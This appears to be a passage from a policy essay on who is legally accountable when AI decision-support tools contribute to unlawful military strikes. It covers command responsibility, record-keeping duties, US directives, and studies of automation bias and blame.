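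In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) doubts that the problem began with AI. Crootof cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military disciplined 16 people for the first, without criminal charges, and nobody for the second. These cases challenge the view that existing law is sufficient, because it produced so little accountability when people made all the mistakes themselves. One possible reply is that the law is adequate but governments don't enforce it.

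*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that there is a dangerous accountability gap. It proposes that judges adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices rather than adopt strict liability, under which a commander would be guilty regardless of fault. This approach is attractive in the clinic case because it might allow a court to convict the general who imposed the tool and the tempo. But command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and the court would need some substitute for that here. Criminal courts are rightly reluctant to stretch an offence after the event, so a new treaty or statute may be a fairer way to close the gap.

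A different remedy is to impose duties before anyone is hurt. An army could be required to record what advice a commander received, which version of the model produced it, and why the commander accepted or rejected it. These records would help investigators, who may otherwise be unable to reconstruct why a system made a recommendation. Dorsey and Bo point out that decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention because the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons. A duty to keep records would apply to both kinds of system. The drawback, as with any rule about checking, is that tired officers may paste in a standard reason.

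Shereshevsky and Shany are most concerned about a problem that records would not address and that can arise even when every decision is lawful. They fear that software will erode what they call the principle of restraint, armies' practice of leaving many lawful targets alone. In their example, the number of lawful targets rises from 100 a year to 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and each target is important enough to justify that death, the deaths would rise from 100 a year to about 18,000 without any violation, because commanders assess proportionality attack by attack.

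They consider presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. In this example, a threshold of five deaths per strike would change nothing, since no strike comes near it. Their alternative is to allow AI-assisted strikes only on high-value targets, which would limit the number of strikes. But someone has to define high value, and Shereshevsky concedes that stricter limits could tempt the defender to hide more of its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software. The argument applies to a language model that plans strikes but hardly at all to one that drafts a logistics annex.

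### American policy in late 2026

The best-known American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 edition requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define a minimum level. It covers weapons, so software that drafts orders or ranks courses of action for a headquarters falls largely outside it. The department's Law of War Manual, revised in 2023, applies to any decision to attack, regardless of which tools contributed to it. Under the manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

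The US-launched political declaration on military AI calls for commanders to "exercise appropriate care" in using such systems. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making a conscious decision in each context, informed by the system's function, the user's training and what the user knows about the target. That would be a sensible standard for a staff using a language model, but the declaration is not binding.

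None of these documents specifies how long a commander must spend on a recommendation or how many a reviewer may approve in a day. The Pentagon also insists on using commercial models for all lawful purposes, so the law, rather than a supplier's terms, limits their use. Amnesty International USA says that in 2025 the administration made deep cuts to the military's programmes for reducing civilian harm. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A second system could well catch an outdated label if it looks at new images and doesn't draw on the same database.

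Witnesses before Congress criticised these arrangements on 16 September 2026, the week of the UN report. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, because the software shortens the time in which anyone could intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that select their own targets. The testimony directly challenges a policy centred on human judgement, but it is not evidence of how much time reviewers had.

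### Does liability make officers check?

Some evidence suggests that accountability helps, but it comes from studies of older machines. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, but those who felt personally responsible checked the automation more. Professionals may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them, and the threat of prosecution years later, in a court their country has not joined, probably adds little.

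Liability can also make people hide behind the machine. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, people judged doctors who followed it more leniently than doctors who departed from it. An officer may expect the same from a board of inquiry. If so, it pays personally to follow the advice when

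chance that it is wrong × blame for following wrong advice < chance that it is right × blame for rejecting right advice

Suppose a model identifies a building as a missile site, but an officer thinks there is a 70% chance that it is a school. On a scale of 10, he expects blame of 3 if he hits a school that the system had listed, and 10 if he spares a missile site that is then used to kill soldiers. His expected blame is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, if he approves the strike and 0.3 × 10, or 3, if he rejects it, so he protects himself by approving a strike on what he thinks is probably a school. If a rule required him to write down his doubts and his reasons, the blame for hitting a school might rise to 8. His expected blame for approving the strike would then be 5.6, and he would reject it.

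The effect of a record depends on what goes into it. A log that shows only which recommendations an officer rejected would push him to accept the model's advice, but having to give reasons for approvals as well would push him to examine it.

Even a well-designed rule making the signing officer liable would not have covered everyone involved at Minab. Egypt Independent cites an official who said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The people best placed to prevent the strike may have been those who maintained the database, who could have updated one entry long before any commander saw it.
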